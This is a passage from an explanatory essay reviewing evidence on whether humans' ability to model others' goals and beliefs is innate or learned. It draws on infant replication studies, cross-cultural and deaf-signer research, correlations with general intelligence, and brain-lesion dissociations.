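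Results from small experiments with babies also often fail to replicate. ManyBabies, a consortium that includes McMillan and colleagues, repeats such experiments in dozens of laboratories at once. One of its projects, in 37 laboratories, failed to find the preference for helpful characters over unhelpful ones that earlier studies had reported. To prefer the helper, a baby has to understand what the other character was trying to do and also care about it. The babies may therefore have understood the goal without caring, or the method may have been at fault, but the result is a good reason not to rely on any single infant study. The case for early goal modelling is stronger than any one study because it draws on several kinds of experiment.

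### Why the evidence on beliefs is weaker

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old babies understand false beliefs. The babies watched an actor put a toy slice of watermelon into one of two boxes. In one version, the toy moved to the other box while she couldn't see. When she came back for it, the babies looked longer if she reached into the box that held the toy, as though they had expected her to reach where she had left it. This is the Sally and Anne test without the questions, and most children don't pass the spoken version until they are about four.

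Other researchers soon reported similar results using different methods. One of the most influential studies, by Southgate, Senju and Csibra in 2007, found that 25-month-olds looked in advance towards the place where a misinformed person would search. But Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to repeat the result, first with 48 children and then with another 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, also failed to repeat it with 160 children, even though they used the original films and their team included two of the original researchers.

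In that last attempt, only about half the children looked towards the right place even when predicting the action required no understanding of beliefs. The films weren't very good at getting toddlers to predict anything. The failed attempts therefore remove evidence that toddlers understand beliefs, but they don't show that toddlers lack that understanding.

In ManyBabies 2, supporters and critics of the early findings designed new films together to try to settle the matter. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Zimmer's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), includes the full manuscript. The manuscript describes a film of a bear chasing a mouse.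 The mouse runs into a tunnel with two exits, comes out of one, and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows the mouse into the tunnel, and while the bear is inside, an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at.

After four rounds of this, the mouse hides in one box and then switches to the other. The bear either watches the switch or stands behind a door and can't see it. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds. This tests whether viewers distinguish a bear that knows where the mouse is from one that doesn't, which the researchers considered easier than tracking a false belief. The averages below are estimates from the study's statistical model. They show the time viewers spent looking at the exit beside the mouse, as a share of the time they spent looking at either exit.

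| Viewers | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults responded as the researchers predicted, and even seemed to expect the ignorant bear to go the wrong way. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern. This is unlikely to be chance, because the data were about 21 times as likely if the bear's knowledge affected responses as if it didn't.

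Nobody knows why this happened. While the mouse changed boxes, toddlers looked back and forth between it and the bear about half as often as adults did, so many may not have noticed what the bear could see. They may also have been bored when the bear knew where the mouse was, because that film was much like the four before it. They may even have understood that the bear didn't know, and expected the mouse to give it a hint. Because the result fits both a complete failure to follow the film and an unusually subtle understanding of it, it is weak evidence for either.

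The researchers report one success, that toddlers used the bear's goal to predict its movements in the first four rounds, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. The correct exit was always the one next to the mouse, so toddlers who just wanted to see the mouse again would also have looked there. Adults looked at that exit more with each round, as expected if they were learning the bear's goal, but toddlers looked at it less. Woodward's experiment and the barrier experiments are better evidence about goals because they separate the goal from other things a baby might find interesting.

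There is still some evidence that toddlers consider other people's beliefs. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), 15-month-olds watched a character who wanted one of two toys in boxes. Someone swapped the toys, sometimes while two would-be helpers were away, and each helper then opened a different box. When judging the helpers, the toddlers took into account what the helpers believed. But the experiment relies on toddlers favouring well-meaning characters, and the 37 laboratories didn't find a similar preference in babies. Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, also found that toddlers of 14 or 15 months don't seem to consider that two people can experience the same object differently, as when one sees a 6 and the other a 9.

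Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, propose a compromise in which children's understanding of belief is practical at first. A toddler playing with a misinformed person can respond suitably to what that person does, but can't think about the belief as an outside observer until preschool age. This might explain why some interactive experiments succeed where experiments using films fail. The proposal also means that even a successful experiment with a toddler may not involve the ability that the Sally and Anne test measures.

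### A built-in mechanism or a skill like reading

Nativists think that much of this ability is innate. The best-known proposal is the theory-of-mind mechanism, which the psychologist Alan Leslie developed from 1987 onwards. He began with pretend play. A toddler who sees her mother talk into a banana as if it were a telephone doesn't become confused about what bananas and telephones are, so she must keep the pretence separate from the facts. Leslie suggested that a special mechanism represents the pretence in four parts: an agent (her mother), an attitude (pretending), a real object (the banana) and a description (that it is a telephone). The same mechanism can represent a false belief if the attitude is believing instead of pretending.

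Leslie argued that three-year-olds who understand pretence still fail the Sally and Anne test because they can't yet suppress a default assumption. Most beliefs are true, so the mechanism treats Sally's as true unless the child overrides it, and the ability to do this matures later. On this account, three-year-olds understand beliefs but can't yet show it on the test. Leslie later separated the part of the system that handles goal-directed action from the part that handles attitudes like belief, so his account doesn't require the two to appear together.

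The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes the general case for nativism in *Innateness in Mind*. By "innate" he means "unlearned", and he points out that an innate trait can still change with experience, as when people who dislike bitter tastes from birth come to enjoy them. Both sides of the debate agree that children learn about minds, but disagree about whether they do so with the same mechanisms they use for everything else or with one that already contains some information about minds. Carruthers looks for three signs that an ability is innate: our ancestors would have benefited from it, people develop it in many different environments, and it appears before babies have had much chance to learn it.

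Cecilia Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith argued in 2014 that children learn mindreading from other people, much as they learn to read print. A mindreader infers what someone thinks from their face and movements, as a reader infers meaning from marks on paper. Both skills take years to acquire and depend on help from people who already have them. Parents give this help when they say things like "She's cross because she thinks you took her shoes". Heyes and Frith accept that babies have simpler abilities to start from, just as they can see and remember before they learn to read. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes extended the argument to imitation and language, claiming that culture gives people some of the mechanisms they think with as well as things to think about.

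She has another explanation for Onishi and Baillargeon's result. The babies had seen the actor's hand go to one box and not the other, so they may have looked longer at a reach into the other box just because that combination of hand and box was newer. Kunin and colleagues' finding leaves this possible, since visual novelty affects looking.

In Heyes's theory, adults can have specialised machinery for understanding beliefs, just as practised readers have for print. She disagrees with Leslie about where the machinery comes from. If she is right about beliefs, reading (b) could be true of that part of the skill even though evolution never selected for it.

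### Growing up with little talk about minds

If children learn about beliefs from conversation, those who miss out on conversation should learn later. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom can't sign well enough to discuss mistaken beliefs. These children tend to pass false-belief tasks years late. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently pass at about the same age as hearing children, so deafness itself doesn't cause the delay.

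In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. The first group to use it had few signs for thinking and knowing, but younger signers learned a richer version. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave members of both groups a false-belief task that used pictures and required very little language. The older signers, who were in their twenties on average, did worse than the younger ones, who were mostly teenagers. Two years later, some of the older signers had started using more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved.

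Conversation also seems to help later on. Dowker and Frye describe a study in which Wu and colleagues trained 40 deaf college students in theory of mind, while another 40 had conversations about physical topics. The trained group improved and ended up with higher scores than the other group. This shows that teaching can raise scores, but not that most people acquire the skill by being taught.

Nativists reply that these tests measure much more than an understanding of beliefs. Carruthers argues that a child who hears the question about Sally must also work out what the experimenter wants to know and decide how to answer, while keeping track of Sally. A child with poor language could easily fail for these reasons. This is a fair point about three-year-olds, and it fits the finding of de Villiers and de Villiers that grammar contributes directly to success on the tests.

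Leslie's explanation works less well for the Nicaraguan signers. They were adults, so the self-control that Leslie says three-year-olds lack should have matured long before, and the task hardly used language. Nativists can still say that early language deprivation harms memory and attention, or that people need words to hold a complicated situation in mind. The study also had fewer than 20 participants. But if understanding beliefs requires words to work properly, then Heyes is at least partly right.

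Other evidence suggests that poor self-control isn't the only obstacle. In a study of 150 Mandarin-speaking children that Dowker and Frye also describe, Li and Leung found that executive function no longer predicted scores on ordinary false-belief tasks once they allowed for age and language. It still predicted scores on harder tasks about what one person thinks another person thinks. De Villiers and de Villiers found that executive function contributed as well, so self-control probably does matter.

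Zimmer reports that 27-month-olds can already tell "know" from "think", and favour the speaker who says "know". This result is consistent with both views. A nativist would take it as a sign that toddlers have the concepts of knowing and thinking before they can talk about them, while Heyes could equally say that the lessons begin early.

Comparisons between cultures partly support both sides. A study in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand found that children in each country began to pass false-belief tasks at about age five, as nativists would predict. But a later study in Samoa found that many eight-year-olds still failed, as did about a third of children aged 10 to 13. Samoans tend to avoid speculating aloud about what others are thinking, so the later result fits Heyes's account well, although the same habit might also make children reluctant to answer.

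The order in which children learn these things also varies between countries. American and Australian children usually understand that people can hold different opinions before they understand that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Chinese and Iranian children tend to learn these two in the opposite order. In all four countries, however, children first learn that people can want different things, as we would expect if understanding desires depends less on local habits of conversation than understanding opinions and knowledge does.

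### Why heritability doesn't settle it

Twin studies can help show whether a skill is inherited. Identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins, so if their scores are also more similar, genes probably account for some of the differences between people. Claire Hughes and Alexandra Cutting (1999) tested 119 pairs of three-year-old twins and concluded that genes explained about two thirds of the variation in theory of mind. Hughes and colleagues (2005) then tested a much larger sample of 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds and found that the environment explained most of the variation. They also found that much of the link between theory of mind and verbal ability came from the environment that twins share, such as their family.

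Neither figure answers the question, though, because heritability is about differences between people. Having two lungs is innate, but its heritability is low because almost everyone's genes lead them to grow two, so genes explain little of the variation in number. Reading has to be taught, yet twin studies show that genes have a large effect on how well children read. Heyes could therefore accept the estimate of two thirds, if it were right, and still hold that children learn the skill from other people.

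Silvestri, Scaini and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, reviewed 19 studies of particular genes and found the results too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion about any of the genes. One of these genes affects how the brain responds to dopamine. In one study, children with a longer version of it understood minds less well. In another, a particular long version was associated with better scores in boys than in girls, and a third study found no effect. This inconsistency isn't evidence against genetic influence, since many genes might each have an effect too small for these studies to detect.

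### Early understanding of goals, later lessons about beliefs

Before they can talk, and to some extent before they can reach, babies treat what others do as aimed at a goal and expect them to pursue it efficiently. This basic part of the skill looks fairly robust. Its early appearance counts in favour of reading (a), that evolution selected for the skill, but only for this part.

This evidence is weaker support for reading (b). Three-month-olds needed to see that a reach had an effect, and one-year-olds applied the same expectations to a circle. The results could reflect a mechanism for understanding agents or a broader grasp of causes, as Herrmann and colleagues suggested for older children. The babies also worked out an actor's goal by watching her, much as any good learner would. Only a starting assumption looks built in, and evolution could supply that without a separate mechanism for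 understanding agents.

Reasoning about false beliefs looks much more like a taught skill. The best evidence that babies can do it has weakened, and the age at which people manage it depends heavily on language. Toddlers may well have some simpler sensitivity to what others know, but nobody has yet measured it reliably.

Understanding goals and understanding beliefs are probably connected. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* followed 45 babies and found that how they looked at people's actions at 10 to 12 months predicted how well they understood false beliefs at age four. This is only suggestive, because the sample was small and measures of individual babies are so unreliable, but it would make sense if understanding beliefs builds on an earlier understanding of goals.

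Adults model goals using more than the abilities that appear in infancy. A baby's assumptions are enough to see that a hand is reaching for a bear. But to tell what Alice wants when she calls Bob's bet, an observer has to know what she believes about his cards. People seem to need years of conversation, as well as those early assumptions, to work out what someone wants when that person may be mistaken.

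## Do people with higher general intelligence understand others better?

Nearly every adult can work out what other people want, but some seem to be better at it than others. If people do this by general reasoning, those with higher general intelligence (*g*, the common factor in mental tests) should be better at it. If they use separate mechanisms, as reading (b) holds, there is less reason to expect a link. Psychologists have tested thousands of people on both general intelligence and understanding others, and found that the two are weakly linked.

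### Why a correlation settles so little

A correlation between general intelligence and understanding others wouldn't show that they share a mechanism, since something like poor schooling could impair two separate mechanisms. Even a theory centred on a special mechanism for understanding others can predict a correlation. On Leslie's account, for example, people need self-control as well as the special mechanism to pass tests of reasoning about beliefs, and self-control also helps with many other tests.

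The lack of a correlation would be just as hard to interpret if adults hardly differed in the skill. In *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS* (2026), all 129 adults got the same score on the simplest part of a theory-of-mind task, so those scores can't correlate with IQ, whatever mechanism produced them.

Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, quote an argument that everyone has basic concepts such as belief and desire after late childhood, so adults can differ only in how well they apply them. Adults may also differ in how much they try to. Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024), in *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, asked 128 students to explain what was happening in film clips. They gave each student one score for how often they mentioned thoughts and feelings, and another for how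 well their explanations fitted the events. They expected students who were more interested in other people's minds to mention thoughts and feelings more often, but self-reported interest predicted neither score. It is still unclear why some adults score higher than others.

### Eyes and stories

The most popular test for adults is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 1997 and revised in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes. For each one, the participant chooses which of four words, such as "playful" or "despondent", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Someone who guessed would get nine right on average, and most groups of adults average about 26.

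Story-based tests rely on reading instead. In the Strange Stories, a character says something that isn't literally true, such as a white lie or an ironic remark, and the participant explains why the character said it. In the Short Stories Questionnaire, a character may blunder, such as by guessing someone's age wrong, and the participant answers questions about what the characters thought and felt.

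*Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 correlations between the Eyes Test and intelligence, from 3,583 people. (This is not the Baker who studied inverse planning.) The average correlation was 0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.29. At that size, someone of above-average intelligence has about a 58 per cent chance of scoring above average on the Eyes Test, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link. This contradicts Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2001), who found no significant correlation in a much smaller sample and suggested that the test was independent of general intelligence.

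The individual results ranged from −0.34, in a group of six men, to 0.80, in a group of 20 people. We would expect much of that spread from small samples. But studies that used the Wechsler scales, the best-known IQ tests, averaged 0.15, while those that used other tests averaged 0.32. Baker and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, though the Wechsler studies included more clinical groups.

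### What unreliable tests do to a correlation

The true link is probably stronger than 0.24, because scores on the Eyes Test contain a lot of random error. If luck accounts for half the differences between people's scores, those scores can't correlate strongly with anything. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. Given the reliability of both tests, psychologists can estimate what the correlation would have been without the error:

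$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

This is the *correction for attenuation*. If the Eyes Test has a reliability of 0.6 and the intelligence test 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.24 / √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.33.

The reliability of the Eyes Test is uncertain. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) estimated it at between 0.55 and 0.85 in nine large samples, which would put the corrected correlation between 0.34 and 0.27. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) cites a review in which the estimates ran from 0.17 to 0.96, with more than half below 0.70, the usual minimum. Even so, the test would have to be extremely unreliable for the true correlation to be strong when the observed one is 0.24.

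Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018) reported a much higher figure in *General Intelligence (G), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind*. They measured *g* with the ACT, an American college admissions test, and theory of mind with the Eyes Test and a stories test. *g* correlated at about 0.34 with each theory of mind test, but at 0.65 with a *latent factor*, a statistical estimate of what the two tests have in common. After they removed *g* from the ACT scores, the remainder hardly predicted theory of mind. They concluded that the link between ACT scores and theory of mind reflects "not much more than *g*".

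The 0.65 follows almost directly from the smaller figures. The two theory-of-mind tests correlated at only 0.27 with each other. Treating 0.27 as the reliability of each test and correcting the 0.34 for it gives 0.34 / √0.27, or 0.65. This correction in effect treats everything the two tests don't share as error, but reading faces and following a story about a blunder could both be real social skills without having much in common. The 0.65 therefore shows that *g* is closely related to the small overlap between these tests, not that it is closely related to understanding people.

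### What kind of thing is *g*?

Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) reanalysed these data and some newer results in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, using 278 students who had taken every test. They argue that Coyle and colleagues' conclusion depends on a particular idea of what *g* is.

On the *reflective* view, *g* is a real ability that causes people to do well on many tests. On the *formative* view, *g* is more like a decathlon score, which sums up how well an athlete runs, jumps and throws but doesn't make anyone run faster. Athletes who do well in one event tend to do well in others because the events require some of the same things, such as strong legs. Mental tests might correlate for a similar reason, because each one uses several mental processes and some of these, such as control of attention, are useful in nearly every test.

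The path from *g* to theory of mind was almost the same in both models, at 0.57 in the reflective model and 0.56 in the formative one. If *g* is a cause, as in the reflective model, this is evidence that general ability produces much of the difference in how well people do on both theory-of-mind tests. If *g* is a summary, as in the formative model, it is evidence only that these tests share some ingredients with the ACT, and the next step is to find out which.

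Navarro and colleagues think the link depends mainly on language. In the formative model, English contributed most to the link and mathematics almost nothing. Removing English weakened the link, while removing mathematics made no difference.

Mathematics scores on their own did correlate with theory of mind, at 0.20 with the Eyes Test and 0.24 with the stories, compared with 0.30 and 0.33 for English. But people who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at English. The correlations in the study imply that among students with the same English score, those who were better at mathematics did no better on the Eyes Test and hardly any better on the stories. Among students with the same mathematics score, those who were better at English still did better on both, with a correlation of about 0.23.

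Language is a plausible explanation, since one test requires people to know what "despondent" means and the other requires them to read. But English was also the best measure of *g* in this study. A single factor extracted from the three ACT subtests would correlate at about 0.95 with English and only 0.72 with mathematics, so a student's mathematics score adds little information about *g* once we know their English score. The results would therefore look much the same whether they depended on language or general ability.

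Other studies suggest that language doesn't fully explain the link. Baker and colleagues found that the Eyes Test correlated about equally with verbal intelligence (0.24) and performance on non-verbal problems (0.25), though they had expected a stronger correlation with verbal intelligence. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* (Dowker, Frye and Tsuji, 2023) describes a study of 112 schoolchildren by Rosso and Riolfo. Both vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning correlated with the Eyes Test, but only non-verbal reasoning predicted it independently. We would expect the opposite if vocabulary explained the whole link.

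### Comparing twins

The link might also arise because some families give children an advantage on both kinds of test. For example, parents who talk a lot with their children might improve the children's vocabulary and their understanding of what others think. If that were the whole explanation, the link would disappear when researchers compared siblings from the same home.

*What's the Link Between Theory of Mind and Other Cognitive Abilities* (Isaksson, Neufeld and Bölte, 2021) compared IQ and Eyes Test scores in 311 Swedish twins aged 8 to 36, many of whom had a developmental diagnosis. Across the whole sample, people with an IQ ten points higher scored 2.7 percentage points higher on the test. Within pairs, a twin whose IQ was ten points higher than their co-twin's scored 2.2 percentage points higher, which is less than one more correct answer out of 36.

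Isaksson and colleagues conclude that genes and upbringing shared by the twins explain part of the link. That may be true, but the drop is small, and the true within-pair figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. More interestingly, most of the estimated link remained, which counts somewhat against the idea that it comes entirely from differences between homes. However, the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for diagnoses and other abilities.

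The same comparison among identical twins could also have ruled out genetic differences. It gave a slightly higher estimate, 2.8 points, but included too few twins to tell whether the true figure was above zero.

### Do the tests measure one ability?

If people use a separate mechanism to understand others, and it works better in some people than in others, those in whom it works well should do well on every test that depends on it. Theory-of-mind tests should then correlate more with one another than with intelligence tests. Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 students a vocabulary test and four theory-of-mind tests: a ten-photograph version of the Eyes Test, the Strange Stories, a task that involved interpreting animated triangles, and questions about false beliefs nested inside other beliefs.

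| Study | Correlations between intelligence or vocabulary and theory-of-mind tests | Correlations among the theory-of-mind tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | about 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Navarro and colleagues | 0.20 to 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Montgomery and colleagues | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

The tests are little or no more closely related to one another than to measures of intelligence. A fifth measure in the study by Montgomery and colleagues asked students how good they were at seeing things from other people's point of view. Their answers correlated at 0.16 with how well they interpreted the triangles, and at 0.10 or less with the other three tests.

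Random error partly explains the low correlations here too, since the short Eyes Test had a reliability of only 0.31 and the Strange Stories 0.48. But correcting for this raises the correlation between these two tests only from 0.08 to about 0.21. The highest correlation, 0.27 between the Strange Stories and the questions about nested beliefs, stayed almost the same when the researchers adjusted for vocabulary and self-control, and correcting for unreliability raises it to about 0.47. Both the stories and the questions require people to keep track of what different characters think, so they may measure a real social skill that the Eyes Test doesn't.

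*Theory of Mind Measurements and Mechanisms* (Navarro Garcia, 2021) tested more directly whether theory of mind is separate from other abilities. It compared three theory-of-mind tests with tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary). A model that treated theory of mind as a third ability didn't fit the results adequately, and did no better than a model that merged it with fluid intelligence. In a further analysis, two of the theory-of-mind tests grouped with the fluid intelligence tests, and the third didn't group with any other test.

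This fits poorly with the view that theory of mind is a single separate ability. It also fits poorly with Coyle and colleagues' view that the tests measure little more than *g*, because then the test that stood alone should have grouped with the intelligence tests too.

### The case against the Eyes Test

Much of this evidence comes from the Eyes Test, which critics doubt measures theory of mind at all. The photographs came from magazines, and the test's creators chose the "correct" words themselves. They tried each photograph on eight judges and kept it if at least five picked the intended word and no more than two picked the same wrong one. Otherwise they changed the options and tried again with new judges. A final check on 225 people used similar rules. The correct answers are therefore based on what most people chose, not on knowledge of what the person in the photograph was feeling.

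*It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article in The Transmitter by some of these critics, reports that when people answered in their own words, fewer than 10 per cent of the answers were similar in meaning to the correct ones. In the usual multiple-choice version, about 70 per cent of answers are correct. In another study, people who saw one of the photographs without any options rated its expression as positive on average, but the test's options for it are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". The critics suggest that people choose "distrustful", the official answer, because it is the least bad of the four.

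If so, some of the correlation with intelligence may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Someone who is good at eliminating wrong answers will do better on the Eyes Test and on many intelligence tests without understanding people any better. The correction for attenuation can't solve this problem, because it adjusts only for random error, and this skill raises scores consistently.

Higgins and colleagues also tested whether the 36 items measure a single ability. A single ability did not account well for the pattern of answers in any of their nine samples, which ranged from 558 to 9,267 people. Separating the photographs into positive, negative and neutral expressions helped only slightly. They also report that in a Chinese study, more than 60 per cent of people chose one of the "wrong" words for one photograph, so that study's researchers changed the official answer.

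The critics want researchers to stop using the Eyes Test, and their case looks strong, at least for studies that use it as their only measure of theory of mind. But other tests also show a weak link with intelligence. Baker and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 36 studies that didn't use the Eyes Test and instead had people judge the emotions, intentions or thoughts that actors were portraying. The average correlation with intelligence was 0.19. The stories tests, which have their own problems, correlated with the ACT about as strongly as the Eyes Test did.

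### Hardly any of this is about goals

Participants in the Eyes Test judge what people are feeling or thinking, and seldom what they want. "Desire" is one of the 36 correct answers, but participants don't have to say what the person desires. The Short Stories Questionnaire is mostly about thoughts and feelings. The Strange Stories come closer to testing whether people understand goals, because explaining a white lie means saying what the speaker hoped to achieve by it. Some of the questions about nested beliefs are about what one character thinks another wants, but they are difficult mainly because participants have to keep track of who thinks what.

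The animated triangles test is the most like goal modelling. In one film, a large triangle seems to be coaxing a small one out of a box, and participants have to work this out from how the triangles move, much as people worked out where Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's dots were heading. Scores had no significant correlation with vocabulary (0.10) and a weak one with the ability to switch between rules (0.17). But this is one test with four short films, and it doesn't measure goal modelling alone, because its scoring also gives credit for descriptions that mention thoughts and feelings.

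We might expect people to vary even less in modelling goals than in the rest of theory of mind, because babies show signs of it before they can talk. Nearly everyone who sees the man bump into the cupboard knows what he wants. To find out whether more intelligent people are better at modelling goals, researchers would need harder cases with known answers, such as predicting what a stranger would give up to reach a goal. None of the tests in these studies uses such cases.

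### What this means for reading (b)

Tests of understanding people correlate with general intelligence at about 0.3, or 0.65 if we count only what two weakly related tests have in common. These results count against two extreme views. We would expect correlations near zero if understanding people were entirely separate from general intelligence and the tests measured it cleanly, and close to 1, after correcting for unreliable tests, if it were nothing but general intelligence.

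Many versions of reading (b) fit results in between. People might have a special mechanism but also need language and attention to use it, or to answer questions about it. They might have several mechanisms, perhaps one for reading faces and another for keeping track of beliefs, which would explain why scores on the different tests are so weakly related. The results fit worst with a single mechanism that works much better in some people than in others, because the scores should then have been more closely related.

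There may still be a mechanism that works about equally well in everyone, which is quite plausible for something as basic as seeing what a person is trying to do. These studies could not have detected it, however many students took part, because it would cause hardly any differences between them.

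## Can brain injury or a developmental condition harm one ability and spare the other?

Even if a mechanism works about equally well in nearly everyone, damage from a stroke might still reveal it. Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when one ability is impaired or absent and another is intact. If an injury left someone unable to tell what others want or think, but still able to reason about everything else, that would be good evidence for reading (b), that the skill has its own mechanisms.

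One person who has lost one ability but kept the other wouldn't be conclusive evidence that the two are separate, because one task may simply be harder. Somebody with a sprained ankle can walk but can't run, even though both use the same legs. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases if another person shows the opposite pattern. Such a pair of cases is called a *double dissociation*. For goal modelling, it would take one person who reasons well but misunderstands people, and another who reasons badly but understands them.

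Even a double dissociation wouldn't show where the mechanisms came from. Some strokes leave people unable to read but still able to talk, and even to write, although humans didn't evolve to read.

### A part of the brain that responds to beliefs

Brain scans of healthy people suggest where to look for such a mechanism. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) scanned 25 adults while they read very short stories. Some stories described a character acting on a false belief, while others required the reader to work out a hidden physical process, such as melting or rusting. The temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, responded more to the belief stories in 22 of the 25 participants.

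The stories about rusting had no people in them, and nothing in them misrepresented the world as a false belief does. A further experiment therefore used stories about photographs or maps that no longer matched reality. In seven people who took part in both experiments, the region responded about twice as strongly to the false-belief stories as to these. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because participants took slightly longer to answer questions about the photographs and maps. Descriptions of a person's clothes and hair produced no more response than descriptions of objects, so mentioning a person wasn't enough to raise the response.

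The psychologist Jason Mitchell disputed this interpretation. The right temporoparietal junction also responds when something appears in an unexpected place, and Mitchell reported in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* that attention tasks and theory-of-mind tasks activate overlapping areas. The region's function might therefore be to shift attention. To answer the question about Sally, a child has to shift attention from where the marble is to where she left it.

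Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, repeated the comparison with sharper scans. The peaks of activity for the two tasks were 6 to 10 millimetres apart, which Mitchell's scans could barely resolve, and the active areas overlapped by only about 3 per cent in individual brains. But each area also responded somewhat to the other task, which Scholz and colleagues think may be because the signal spread from one area to its neighbour.

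Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, used five tasks and found evidence for both sides of the dispute. One part of the right temporoparietal junction was active in all five tasks, while other parts were specific to attention or to beliefs. The dispute isn't settled, according to *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, but some tissue in this area does seem to be specialised for thinking about what others believe.

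It is less clear that this tissue also handles goals. Saxe and Powell (2006), in *It's the thought that counts*, found that the junction responded when people read about a character's thoughts but not about other inner states, such as feeling hungry or tired. In her doctoral thesis, *What functional magnetic resonance imaging can tell us about theory of mind* (2003), Saxe concluded that a different region, slightly further forward, represents goal-directed action. But in Saxe and Kanwisher's participants, the junction did respond to stories about what a character wanted or intended, possibly because a story about what someone wants usually makes the reader think about what that person believes, too.

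### Two patients with opposite problems

Scans show which parts of the brain are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. The patient G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher, provided an unusually good test of this because a rare stroke had damaged the inner surfaces of both her frontal lobes, where many imaging studies had found activity when people thought about minds. *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'* (Bird, Castelli and colleagues, 2004) describes what she could and couldn't do afterwards.

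She had great trouble with planning. In one test, she had limited time to attempt part of each of six tasks, but she spent more than eight minutes naming pictures and attempted only two of the tasks. At home, she sometimes cooked for children who had moved out long before. Her memory was also poor. She still did well on several standard tests of executive function, such as sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, so the damage was selective even within executive function.

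G.T.'s understanding of other people seemed almost unimpaired. She made no mistakes on the Strange Stories about white lies and bluffs. She put picture stories in the right order and recognised eight of ten social blunders, which was within the normal range. She differed clearly from healthy people only in judging embarrassment. In one story, Sandra is in a hurry and wheels a full trolley to a checkout for ten items or fewer. G.T. thought Sandra wouldn't be embarrassed, because it was an honest mistake. G.T. understood what Sandra meant to do, and may only have underestimated how embarrassed Sandra would feel.

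*Dissociation between 'theory of mind' and executive functions in a patient* (Fine, Lumsden and Blair, 2001) describes B.M., a man of 32 who had the opposite problem. His left amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion, had been damaged, probably since birth or early childhood. He passed all 16 tests of executive function he was given. He also passed two simple false-belief tasks, including the one about Sally and Anne. But he failed all three tasks about what one person thinks another person thinks, although he remembered the stories correctly. He could explain nine out of ten cartoons with purely physical jokes, but only one out of ten that depended on what a character was thinking.

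Together, G.T. and B.M. form a double dissociation between planning and understanding minds, though both cases have flaws. Doctors had diagnosed B.M. with schizophrenia and Asperger's syndrome, and he was taking antipsychotic medication, so his amygdala damage may not have caused his impairment. That matters less here, since one ability was impaired and the other spared whatever the cause. A bigger problem is that he scored a point on the thinking cartoons only if he used a word for a mental state, so he may have understood some of them but explained them in other terms.

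The two cases also provide little evidence about general intelligence, because both people had average IQs. G.T.'s was 102, down from an estimated 121 before the stroke, and B.M.'s was 103. Finding that someone with an average IQ is bad at planning doesn't show that a person can understand others without being able to reason.

### When the damage is more widespread

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia provides a closer test of general intelligence. The disease gradually destroys the front of the brain, and patients often become tactless or impulsive well before they do badly on ordinary mental tests. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, compared 35 patients with 14 healthy people. Even the 16 patients with milder symptoms were much worse than the healthy people at recognising social blunders, but they did nearly as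 well on classic executive tests such as card sorting.

Roca and colleagues also estimated each person's *g* from a separate set of tests. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the patients no longer did significantly worse than healthy people on the classic executive tests, but they were still worse at spotting blunders. Among people in the same group, those with higher *g* were no better at spotting blunders. We would not expect this if recognising a blunder depended only on general intelligence.

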